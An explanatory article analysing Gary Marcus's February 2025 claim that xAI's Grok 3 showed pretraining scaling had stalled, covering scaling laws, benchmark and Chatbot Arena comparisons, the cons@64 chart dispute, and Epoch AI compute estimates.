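# Gary Marcus's claim that Grok 3 showed pretraining scaling had stalled

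## What Marcus said about Grok 3 and what "stalled" would mean

Grok 3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to write, answer questions and produce computer code. The American company xAI released it in February 2025. The Nightly's *xAI chatbot Grok 3* reported that Elon Musk had founded xAI two years earlier to challenge OpenAI and Google. Musk promised that Grok 3 would be the smartest AI in the world, and xAI used many times more computing power to build it than it had used for its predecessor, Grok 2. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who has criticised language models for years, wrote on the night of the launch that Grok 3 was a modest improvement for a great deal of computing, and nothing like human-level intelligence.

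The claim that Grok 3 showed pretraining scaling had stalled is a short summary of Marcus's view, and it combines three statements. The first is that pretraining, the stage of training that uses most of the text, stopped improving models as much as its past results predict. The second, which is weaker, is that each further increase in computing power improves models less than the one before. The third is that pretraining has not produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. These statements need different evidence, and Marcus did not assert all three with the same force.

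### Pretraining and scaling laws

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. The model takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to hold a conversation or, for reasoning models, to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra computing power a reasoning model uses while answering is called test-time compute. Grok 3 had both an ordinary mode and a reasoning mode called "Think".

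Researchers track pretraining by the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. In the usual units, a loss of 3.0 means roughly that the model gives the correct next token a 5% probability, and a loss of 2.1 means about 12%.

The belief that more pretraining reliably gives a better model owes much to one paper from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss of each against the resources that went into it. The points lay close to a simple curve. For a developer who divides a budget well between model size and data, the loss L depends on the training compute C (the total number of arithmetic operations) like this:

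L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The value of C₀ depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is what matters. Multiply the compute by ten, and the loss shrinks by a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains, and so on. For a model that starts, say, at a loss of 3.00, the formula gives:

| Compute (first model = 1) | Loss | Drop from the row above |
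| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The first step in the table adds 9 units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.33. The second adds 90 units and lowers it by 0.29, so each added unit lowers the loss by less than a tenth as much as before. "Diminishing returns" here means that each equal addition of compute brings a smaller gain than the last. The formula has had this property since 2020, so it was known before Grok 3.

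A stall, by contrast, means gains that fall clearly short of the curve, or that stop. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, says that people who complain of diminishing returns really mean a result "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". Gwern argued this at more length in November 2024, in a comment on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Sumner had read a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next big model, known internally as Orion, had disappointed, and took it as a sign that extra data was yielding smaller and smaller gains. Gwern replied that developers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used them to plan their models. In Gwern's view, the rumours were interesting only because they hinted at trouble beyond that, and they were too vague to show what kind.

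Most of the possible troubles Gwern lists are not stalls in the strict sense. Training might have become unstable. The lab might not have increased compute enough, since the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were each around a hundredfold. The model might predict text as well as the scaling law implies and still do no better on benchmarks (standard tests), or do better on benchmarks while users find it no more useful. Only one item on the list, a model that trains normally but predicts text worse than the scaling law implies, contradicts the law itself.

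Marcus is right to insist, as he often does, that the scaling laws a stall would be measured against are observed regularities and not laws of physics. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end of their data, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The curve also assumes that model size and data grow together, so a developer who enlarges the model but runs short of text will see the gains shrink faster. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) sets out, the more common formula now adds a constant, or floor, for the part of the loss that no model can remove because natural text is partly unpredictable. Under that formula, every tenfold step removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor, so the total levels off towards the floor even without a stall. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still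 describes it as unclear why the loss follows a power law at all.

The formula relates compute to how well a model predicts text, so it also doesn't cover AGI. A lab's models could keep improving at the rate the formula gives for years without the lab ever building a machine that reasons reliably.

### What Marcus wrote, in order

Marcus had been saying for some months before Grok 3 that the easy gains were ending. In his November 2024 post *CONFIRMED*, he defined scaling as adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes", and declared that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. In another post that month, *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, he was a little more careful, writing that he "strongly" suspected pure scaling had reached that point. He wrote that adding data and compute had worked miracles for a while, but that those days "may well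 be over".

Marcus made his most sweeping statement of February 2025 four days before the Grok 3 launch, and it was about OpenAI. On 13 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, published the same day, Marcus (2025) treated the modest name as an admission. He described pure scaling as "adding more data and more parameters". He inferred that Orion had probably "never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied", wrote of "the death of pure scaling", and called it a myth that anyone could predict a system's performance from its data and parameters alone. He based this on the name and a *Wall Street Journal* report of delays and rising costs, not on any measurement of the model. He conceded in the same post that scaling is useful, though never "the whole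 answer".

Musk was meanwhile raising expectations for Grok 3. In July 2024 he had promised the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by that December, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk claims xAI's Grok 3 is the "smartest AI on Earth"*. The model was released two months late. In the week before the launch he told a summit in Dubai that, in xAI's own tests, Grok 3 was outperforming anything released that the company knew of, and on Saturday 15 February he posted on X that it would be the "smartest AI on earth", as TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s ‘Scary Smart’ Rival to ChatGPT Releases Monday* reported. xAI appears to have repeated the claim after the launch, judging by Wccftech's *xAI Claims Grok 3 Is the World's Smartest AI* (2025).

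Musk and three colleagues demonstrated Grok 3 by livestream on the evening of 17 February. That night Marcus, in *Grok 3 Hot Take*, called the event a "carbon copy" of other companies' demos. He saw "slightly better than before results on benchmarks" and a lot more training, apparently with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but no major leap and no cure for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. He first wrote that nobody knew whether Grok 3 was smarter than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet fully released, then added in an update that it probably was not. He ended the post with "Pure pretraining scaling has clearly failed to produce AGI."

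Marcus tried the model himself for a couple of hours the next day and reported its mistakes in *Grok 3 Beta in Shambles* (Marcus, 2025). xAI had used 15 times as much computing power as for Grok 2, but the mistakes still struck him as "awfully familiar". He added that if the field still behaved like a science, people would look at the half a trillion dollars spent on testing the scaling idea and consider trying something else.

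Marcus (2025) gave the fullest version of the claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, an essay published in *Fortune* on 19 February. He listed several recent "cracks in the scaling edifice" and put Grok 3 last, as perhaps the most significant. He objected that it was unreliable and still made the old blunders despite so much compute. Later, in a passage on test-time compute, he wrote that companies were turning to that method because merely scaling compute and data is "no longer bringing the massive returns it once did". As evidence for the slowdown, he cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that models were hitting a ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, who had said that some scepticism about scaling laws was healthy. He concluded that pure scaling "has not worked", but allowed that scaling "may be part of the solution".

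In the same essay, Marcus reprinted the two central paragraphs of his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He had argued there that predicting words well is not the same as comprehension, and that the scaling laws might stop holding, as the long trend of improvement in computer chips arguably had. He continues both arguments in his writing on Grok 3, with a much larger model as the example.

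### Is "stalled" his claim?

These texts make five separate claims, and each compares Grok 3, or scaling in general, with something different.

| Claim | Where he makes it | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 is probably not the smartest AI | Marcus, 17 February | The best rival models, above all o3 |
| Its gain was small for the compute | Marcus, 17 February | Results "before", and the compute of Grok 2 |
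| The old kinds of error persist | Marcus, 18 February; Marcus, 19 February | Earlier language models |
| Returns to scaling have fallen | Marcus, 13 February, on Orion; Marcus, 19 February | Earlier rounds of scaling |
| Pure scaling has not produced AGI | Marcus, 17 February; Marcus, 19 February | Human ability |

"Stalled" is stronger than nearly all of these statements, and the word doesn't appear in any of the four February texts. The closest phrase is "hit a wall", in the title of the post about Orion. In *Fortune*, Marcus wrote more cautiously that there were signs that pure scaling "might in fact be hitting a wall". He said outright that returns used to be massive and no longer are, but that is consistent with the 2020 formula.

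Marcus's posts on X go no further than his blog post, at least those that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected that week in *Go Grok Yourself*. The launch-night thread makes the same points as the blog post, almost word for word. In a follow-up, Marcus endorsed the verdict of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher with early access to the model, and called Grok 3 "a contender, but not AGI, and not light years ahead of o3". Mowshowitz remarked that the two men's statements were compatible but their moods were very different. He was also impatient with anyone who now measured the release against AGI, which he regarded as moving the goalposts. A news report that week, carried by CCStartup, described Marcus as sceptical that scaling laws "will hold", which is a doubt about the future.

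Marcus's wording later hardened. At the end of February, writing about GPT-4.5, he said he had been right that pure scaling would "hit a wall, or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns", a line that AGI Friday's *Gary the Bear Doubles Down* quotes to mock it. The "or at least" leaves open whether he meant a stall or just the results normally expected from the formula. By April, after Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed many people, Marcus (2025) had dropped the hedge, writing in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that "scaling has run out". That is a claim of a stall, but he made it two months later and about another model.

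### The argument in steps

Marcus never set out his case about Grok 3 as a formal argument. Put together from the February texts, it goes roughly like this:

1. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 15 times the compute of Grok 2.
2. Most of the extra compute went into pretraining, and xAI changed nothing fundamental in the method, so Grok 3 is a fair test of pure scaling.
3. Grok 3 was only slightly better than the models before it.
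4. Grok 3 still made the kinds of error that earlier models made.
5. If pretraining still paid off as it used to, so large an increase in compute would have brought a clear leap in ability and made those errors much rarer.
6. Therefore pretraining no longer pays off as it used to.

Marcus states the first, third and fourth premises but not the second or fifth, though the conclusion needs both. He wrote on launch night that he had noticed nothing truly original, which fits the second premise, but in the same post he counted Grok 3 as a new entry among the models that use test-time compute. The third premise has an important ambiguity. "Slightly better than before" could mean better than Grok 2 or better than what OpenAI and others had already shown. Marcus was complaining that the demo copied everyone else's, which suggests the second reading, but the figure of 15 times the compute compares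 Grok 3 with Grok 2.

This argument would show a stall only if its fifth premise specified the gain that the scaling law predicts and someone showed that Grok 3 missed it. With the 2020 exponent, 15 times the compute should lower the loss by about 13%. Marcus gives no loss for either model. His evidence is benchmark results and mistakes, and the formula does not predict how many mistakes a 13% lower loss should remove.

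The claim about AGI is separate. It needs only the second premise and the observation, which hardly anyone disputed, that Grok 3 was not AGI. Together they imply that pure scaling had not produced AGI by February 2025, at the largest size xAI had tried. They don't establish whether more scaling could produce it later. On that question, Marcus relied on his older argument that predicting words is not understanding.

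## How much better Grok 3 was than its rivals

Marcus's argument requires that Grok 3 was only slightly better than the models before it and still made the same kinds of mistakes. The repeated mistakes are easy to confirm, but the size of the improvement depends on the test and on how many attempts the model gets at each question.

### Scores without reasoning

The simplest comparison is between models working without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), its announcement of 19 February, compares Grok 3's ordinary mode with four rivals of this kind: Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table below covers six of xAI's eight tests and shows the best rival on each. The last column compares failure rates. On GPQA, for example, Claude failed 35.0% of the questions and Grok 3 failed 24.6%, which is 30% fewer.

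| Test | What it measures | Grok 3 | Best rival | Change in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing short programs | 57.0% | 40.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 28% fewer |
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 52.2% | 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) | 21% fewer |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by web search | 75.4% | 65.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 30% fewer |
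| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge across many subjects | 79.9% | 79.1% (Gemini 2.0) | 4% fewer |
| MMMU | Questions about images and diagrams | 73.2% | 72.7% (Gemini 2.0) | 2% fewer |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 43.6% | 44.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 1% more |

"Slightly better" fits the bottom half of this table but not the top half. In programming, Grok 3 led its best rival by 17 points, which is a large margin.

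Differences between models look smaller than they are when scores are near the top of a test's range. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's failures, just as going from 50% to 75% does, but the gain is 5 points instead of 25. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. *o3 Oh My* makes this point about GPQA, where nobody knows exactly how high a perfect model would score. *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, at 99.0%, so no successor can beat it by more than a point on that test.

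The compression of scores near the ceiling doesn't explain the near-tie on MMLU-Pro. Even if a tenth of its questions were impossible to answer correctly, Grok 3 would have missed only about 7% fewer of the rest than Gemini did. On SimpleQA, both models scored below 45%, far from any ceiling. Grok 3 had big leads on problems that take several steps to work out, but no lead in recalling facts.

Grok 3's 13-point lead in mathematics is also less solid than it looks. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year across two papers, so 13 points is about four problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions soon after the problems come out, found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than expected from their 2025 results, after allowing for how hard human contestants found each year's papers.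 The likely reason is that the 2024 problems were already online and had ended up in training data. This would have helped Grok 3's rivals too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

xAI chose which tests to publish. At the launch it showed four, where models like DeepSeek-R1 had arrived with 10 to 20, and Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" for that reason. Wccftech (2025) relayed complaints that three of the hardest tests were missing: FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of subjects).

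### First place on the Chatbot Arena

xAI also pointed to a score of 1402 on the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes how it works: users type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and pick the one they like better, and the site turns the votes into Elo scores, as in chess. According to Capacity's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*, an early version of Grok 3 was the first model to reach 1400. The previous leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 1385, GPT-4o had 1377, and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, had 1353.

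Under the standard Elo formula, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of its match-ups:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 17-point gap between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash implies that voters would prefer Grok 3 52.4% of the time. Even against o1, which was 49 points behind, they would prefer Grok 3 only 57% of the time.

The ranking also has known weaknesses. It measures what users like rather than what is correct. Interconnects notes that it favours models that rarely refuse requests, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked low given how useful it was. xAI wanted a chatbot with few restrictions, so this bias probably helped Grok 3, though how much is unknown.

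In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high by luck alone, which is more than half of Grok 3's lead over Gemini. xAI also put Grok 3 on the Arena early, under the code name "chocolate", but that alone doesn't mean it picked the best of many versions.

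### The chart with 64 attempts

The loudest argument was about Think, Grok 3's reasoning mode. xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which had been held only days earlier, making it less likely that the model had seen the problems. In a chart, xAI compared this with a score of about 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" effort setting. But xAI had Grok 3 answer each problem 64 times and scored its most common answer, a method called cons@64 ("cons" is short for "consensus"), while the OpenAI figure came from single attempts.

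A model can score higher if it attempts each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Suppose an exam has three problems. The model answers the first correctly in 90% of its attempts. It answers the second correctly in only 40%, but no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. On the third, it is right in 30% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 60%. With one attempt at each problem, its average score is 53%. With 64 attempts and a vote, the same model almost certainly gets the first two right and the third wrong, scoring 67% but using 64 times as much computing power.

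An OpenAI employee objected on X that the comparison was unfair, Data Phoenix reported. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had drawn its own charts in the same way. Data Phoenix didn't fully accept this defence, because OpenAI had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with one. In *Grok Grok*, Mowshowitz called xAI's charts "more or less cheating" but not lying, since the part of each bar that came from extra attempts had a lighter colour. Reporting scores from multiple attempts was fairly common. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* notes that Anthropic did so for that model a week later, alongside scores from single attempts.

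The scores below are for the 2025 AIME, with one attempt per problem. xAI reported the two Grok scores itself, and the others are *MathArena*'s averages over four runs.

| Model | Score with one attempt |
| --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% |

So the full-size Grok 3 drops from first place to fourth, behind its own smaller version. MathArena later tested the smaller version and got 81.7%, which supports xAI's single-attempt figure for that model. The order in the table is uncertain because the exam is so short. MathArena estimates the random error of a score p on N answers as the square root of p(1 − p)/N, which is about 8 points for a score of 77.3% on 30 answers. More runs reduce this error, but the 9-point gap between Grok 3 and o3-mini could still be partly luck.

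The extra attempts misled some readers who liked the model. *Grok 3 Scales Up* concluded that Grok 3 had advanced the state of the art "by ample margins", citing its 85% on GPQA against 80% for o3-mini. The 85% is a 64-attempt score. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published later that year, lists Grok 3 at 84.6% with the vote and 80.2% without it, which is about level with o3-mini. The same article makes a better argument for xAI when it points out that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench even in its usual mode.

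The models' scores were even closer on harder problems. In March, MathArena had human experts grade the models' full written proofs for the US mathematical olympiad out of 42 points. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 each got 2.0, o1-pro (the strongest version of o1) got 1.2 and o3-mini got 0.9, differences too small to mean anything. Because all the scores were near zero, the test could have missed a real gap between the models, as can also happen when all scores are near the maximum.

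OpenAI had not yet released o3, the full-size version of o3-mini. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Willison noted its scores of 96.7% on the 2024 AIME and 87.7% on GPQA. These are higher than anything xAI reported for Grok 3, even when Grok 3 had 64 attempts. On launch night an OpenAI employee posted more o3 results, which led Marcus to add that Grok 3 was probably not smarter than o3. He was right about the announced model. The o3 that customers got in April was closer to Grok 3. Google DeepMind's table lists it at 83.3% on GPQA, though perhaps not at its highest effort setting.

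### What Karpathy and Marcus found by hand

Andrej Karpathy tried Grok 3 for about two hours and published his results, which *Go Grok Yourself* reprints at length. He judged Grok 3 with Think to be about as good as o1-pro, which OpenAI sold for $200 a month, and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

His most telling test was to give Grok 3 the paper on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and ask how much computation was used to train it. The paper doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the answer requires estimating it from the size of the text. Grok 3 with Think got it right, and o1-pro failed. But Grok 3 could not decode a message hidden in an emoji, and when he asked for tricky tic-tac-toe boards it produced nonsense, as o1-pro had. Without Think, it gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "Lollapalooza", but it got both right with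 Think on. DeepSearch, its web research tool, sometimes cited URLs that don't exist.

Marcus said this review fitted his own view, and on the substance it does. Mowshowitz remarked that Marcus and Karpathy agreed but sounded very different. They sounded different because they were comparing Grok 3 with different things. Karpathy was impressed that a team which had started from scratch about a year earlier had caught up with OpenAI's best product, while Marcus was comparing it with Musk's promises and with AGI.

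Marcus ran his own tests the next day. Grok 3 got his first question right, a comparison of two decimals much like the one it had got wrong for Karpathy. But it then drew a poor bicycle in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), and a second try with Think was not much better. It also gave him the wrong date, although it gave the right one to other people and to him on a later try.

The longest of his examples involved DeepSearch. He asked it for the major cities west of Denver with their populations. The list used a cutoff of 100,000 people but left out Billings, Montana, which has 117,116, and every city in Canada, including Vancouver. He then asked, "what happened to Billings, Montana?", meaning why it was missing from the list. The answer described a recent earthquake there, but Marcus looked it up and found no such earthquake. When he challenged both errors, the reply called the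 omission of Billings an oversight but still described the earthquake as real, and it treated February 2025 as a future date.

These examples show that Grok 3 could still invent an event and then defend it. One clear case is enough to show this, and the made-up web addresses Karpathy reported are independent support. The examples don't show how often it happened, because Marcus presented his list as a sample of the problems he had seen and didn't count the questions that went well. If he asked 60 questions, a model that gets 5% of such questions wrong would have about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake, and a model that gets 20% wrong would be practically certain to make one. Someone looking for failures would very likely find some with either model, even though the first makes a quarter as many mistakes. Marcus's wider argument depends on the error rate, and his tests don't show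 whether it had fallen.

Counting such errors properly requires a fixed set of questions and a score that separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. SimpleQA provides the questions, but xAI reports only the share that Grok 3 answered correctly, 43.6%. The other 56.4% could be wrong answers, admissions of ignorance or any mixture of the two. The scores do show that models of the same period differed widely in recalling facts. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 19.3%.

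### "Smartest AI on Earth"

Musk's slogan was at most partly true in February 2025. Grok 3 was probably the best available model that answered without reasoning first, at least for mathematics, science and programming, and it ranked first in the Arena's popular vote. Among reasoning models it was one of the best few, but it had no clear lead over o1-pro or o3-mini, and OpenAI had already shown better results from o3. Marcus's "slightly better than before" is closer to the truth than the slogan, though it understates how good Grok 3 was without reasoning.

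Any lead Grok 3 had was brief. Within about a week Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took first place on another set of tests, LiveBench, according to *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*. It was still well behind Grok 3 in competition mathematics. On 25 March, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone straight to the top of the Arena. Grok 3 had held first place there for five weeks at most. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gives the scores soon after Gemini's release as 1437 for Gemini, 1406 for an updated GPT-4o and 1402 for Grok 3.

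## Whether a small lead over rivals shows falling returns to compute

Marcus reasoned that xAI had used far more compute than its rivals and come out only slightly ahead, so additional compute must improve models less than it used to. That follows only if Grok 3 and its rivals were alike in everything except compute. Most replies to him cited other differences between the models.

### How much compute xAI used

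xAI has never published a total. xAI's announcement gave the figure as "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming those models. At the launch, xAI's researchers compared Grok 3 with their own previous model and put the increase at 10 to 15 times, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Marcus took the top of that range.

The main outside estimates of Grok 3's training compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Its first estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which it labelled high-precision. By mid-2026 it had cut the estimate by about a quarter, to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and labelled it "likely".

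A rough check supports the lower number. R&D World relayed a figure of about 200 million GPU-hours, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 83 days. Nvidia's H100, the chip xAI used, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual number format. At full speed, 200 million hours would therefore give 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Large training runs typically reach about 40% of full speed, which gives 2.9 × 10²⁶.

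The table below sets Epoch AI's mid-2026 compute estimates beside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI explains that the index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, at 150.

| Model | First released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 3's compute as a multiple | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
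| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 130.0 |
| Grok 2 (score for December version) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 130.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | no estimate | – | 134.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 106 | 133.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 139.1 |

The compute estimate for Claude is the least reliable. Epoch AI calls it speculative, and an earlier version was inferred from Claude's benchmark scores. An estimate made that way can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, provided some independent support when he said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests roughly as much compute as GPT-4.

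Two missing numbers matter more than the total compute. One is the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the Think mode. Before the launch, Musk posted that pretraining was complete with ten times the compute of Grok 2, so pretraining probably took most of the compute. But xAI also described the scale of its reinforcement learning as unprecedented, and it was still training the model when it announced Grok 3.

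The other is Grok 3's pretraining loss. xAI could have measured the loss of Grok 2 and Grok 3 on the same text and compared the drop in loss with the 11% to 13% that the 2020 scaling law implies, but it published no such comparison.

### Erdil's two readings

Ege Erdil wrote the fullest analysis for Epoch AI within days of the launch. He noted that GPT-4 had used about ten times the compute of earlier models, and that no developer had released a model with another tenfold increase until Grok 3. Progress in between came mostly from better methods and data, so Grok 3 was the first chance in two years to see what a large increase in compute would do.

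Erdil thought one could read the result either way. The bearish reading is that Grok 3 seemed to improve on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5, although compute grew roughly tenfold in both cases. The bullish reading is that Grok 3 was the best base model available by a meaningful margin, as one would expect from its compute.

Erdil resolved the conflict by arguing that xAI lagged in algorithmic efficiency, so it got less capability from a given amount of compute. Grok 2 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 and still wasn't among the leading models when it came out. If xAI's methods were worse than Anthropic's, comparing Grok 3 with Claude would mix the effects of compute and method. Erdil preferred to compare Grok 3 with Grok 2, since both came from xAI, and he saw "massive differences in performance" between them. He expected the next base models from OpenAI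 and Anthropic to improve on their predecessors by about as much. The release of GPT-4.5 at the end of the month was the first test of that forecast.

Epoch AI's index, which didn't exist when Erdil wrote, gives rough numbers for these gaps. The scores below come from an earlier edition of the index that includes the original GPT-3.5, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Step | Gain in index points |
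| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Grok 3 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Grok 3 | 8.7 |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 8.4 |

The bearish reading holds when Grok 3 is compared with the Claude that Anthropic was selling in February 2025, but not with the version from eight months earlier. Grok 3's gain over Grok 2 is about as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, as Erdil thought. These measurements are imprecise, though. The uncertainty range for GPT-3.5 alone runs from 104 to 122, and a one-point gain near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one near the top.

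### What a lag in method costs

Erdil also gave a way to convert compute into time. At the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 5 months, so a developer can reach the same capability with half the compute 5 months later. A tenfold gain takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings:

3.3 × 5 months ≈ 17 months

Erdil used this figure to forecast progress during 2025, but it also implies that a developer whose methods are 17 months out of date needs ten times the compute to match its rivals. If xAI was that far behind, Grok 3 should have roughly tied with its rivals even if returns to compute had not fallen, and a small lead would be slightly better than expected. If efficiency only triples each year, the lag would have to be about 25 months, the time a tenfold gain would take.

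The best evidence that xAI was so far behind is DeepSeek-V3, which scored about 2 points higher than Grok 2 with a ninth of the compute. Epoch AI is confident of both compute figures. At one doubling of efficiency every 5 months, a ninefold difference equals 16 months of progress. Grok 2 first came out four months before DeepSeek-V3, which explains part of that gap, but a large gap remains.

Anthropic's lead looks smaller. The December version of Grok 2 roughly matched the Claude from six months earlier, with about the same estimated compute. A six-month lead is equivalent to only 2.3 times as much compute, which would explain some of Grok 3's disappointing margin over Claude but would not come close to offsetting a tenfold difference in compute. The estimate for Claude is too uncertain for this to refute Erdil, but his explanation is better supported for DeepSeek than for Anthropic, the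 company in his own example.

### What the Grok 2 comparison leaves out

Erdil conceded that comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2 probably overstates the effect of scaling "slightly", because xAI was also catching up on methods. By his own conversion rate, the overstatement could be larger. The models came out six months apart, and six months of ordinary progress in methods is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute. Combined with the 12-fold increase in compute, that is equivalent to 27 times the compute with the old methods. If each doubling of compute brings the same gain, better methods account for a quarter of the improvement. If xAI also made up six months of its lag in that time, better methods are equivalent to 5.3 times the compute and account for 40% of the improvement.

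Both of Erdil's arguments also require that xAI did little catching up in method between Grok 2 and Grok 3. A lag can explain Grok 3's small lead over its rivals only if xAI was still well behind them in method when it trained the model. The comparison with Grok 2 is fair only if that lag stayed about the same between the two models. The more xAI caught up, the more of the gain over Grok 2 came from method, and the less the remaining lag can explain the small lead.

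Neither comparison isolates pretraining. Comparing Grok 3 with Claude understates the value of compute if xAI's methods were worse, while the comparison with Grok 2 overstates it if xAI's methods had improved. A clean test would be to train several models with the same method and vary only the compute, as the OpenAI researchers did for the 2020 scaling law. Marcus needed such a test to infer falling returns from a small lead, because a company with worse methods would also have had a small lead if returns had held steady. Erdil's defence can't establish that returns held steady, either.

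### Other defences of scaling

Alberto Romero was far more enthusiastic. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3*, he called the model perhaps the clearest victory yet for the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that in AI's history, general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human cleverness. Romero contrasted xAI, which used a very large cluster, with DeepSeek, which had to get more out of fewer chips. He thought DeepSeek would have done much better with xAI's hardware, so its success was no argument against scale.

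Two of Romero's concessions weaken the essay as a reply to Marcus. He admitted that nobody outside xAI knew whether the company had changed the model's architecture or how heavily it had optimised its training, so he could not attribute the result to scale alone. He also wrote that in 2024 companies had found that "simply making models larger was yielding diminishing returns", and had turned to reinforcement learning and test-time compute instead. Marcus had said much the same. Romero still counted this as a success for scaling because, as he put it, a developer that hits a wall changes what it scales. Marcus's "pure scaling" excludes that change. On Romero's definition, scaling fails only if extra compute stops helping wherever a developer spends it, and Marcus had never claimed that.

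Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, said in a post that *Go Grok Yourself* reprints that Grok 3's early scores suggested the "pre-training scaling law continues with linear improvements to 10x compute". He meant that each tenfold increase in compute still adds about the same amount of performance. That is a pattern of diminishing returns, and Mollick said that pretraining could still bring some improvement, "though at great cost".

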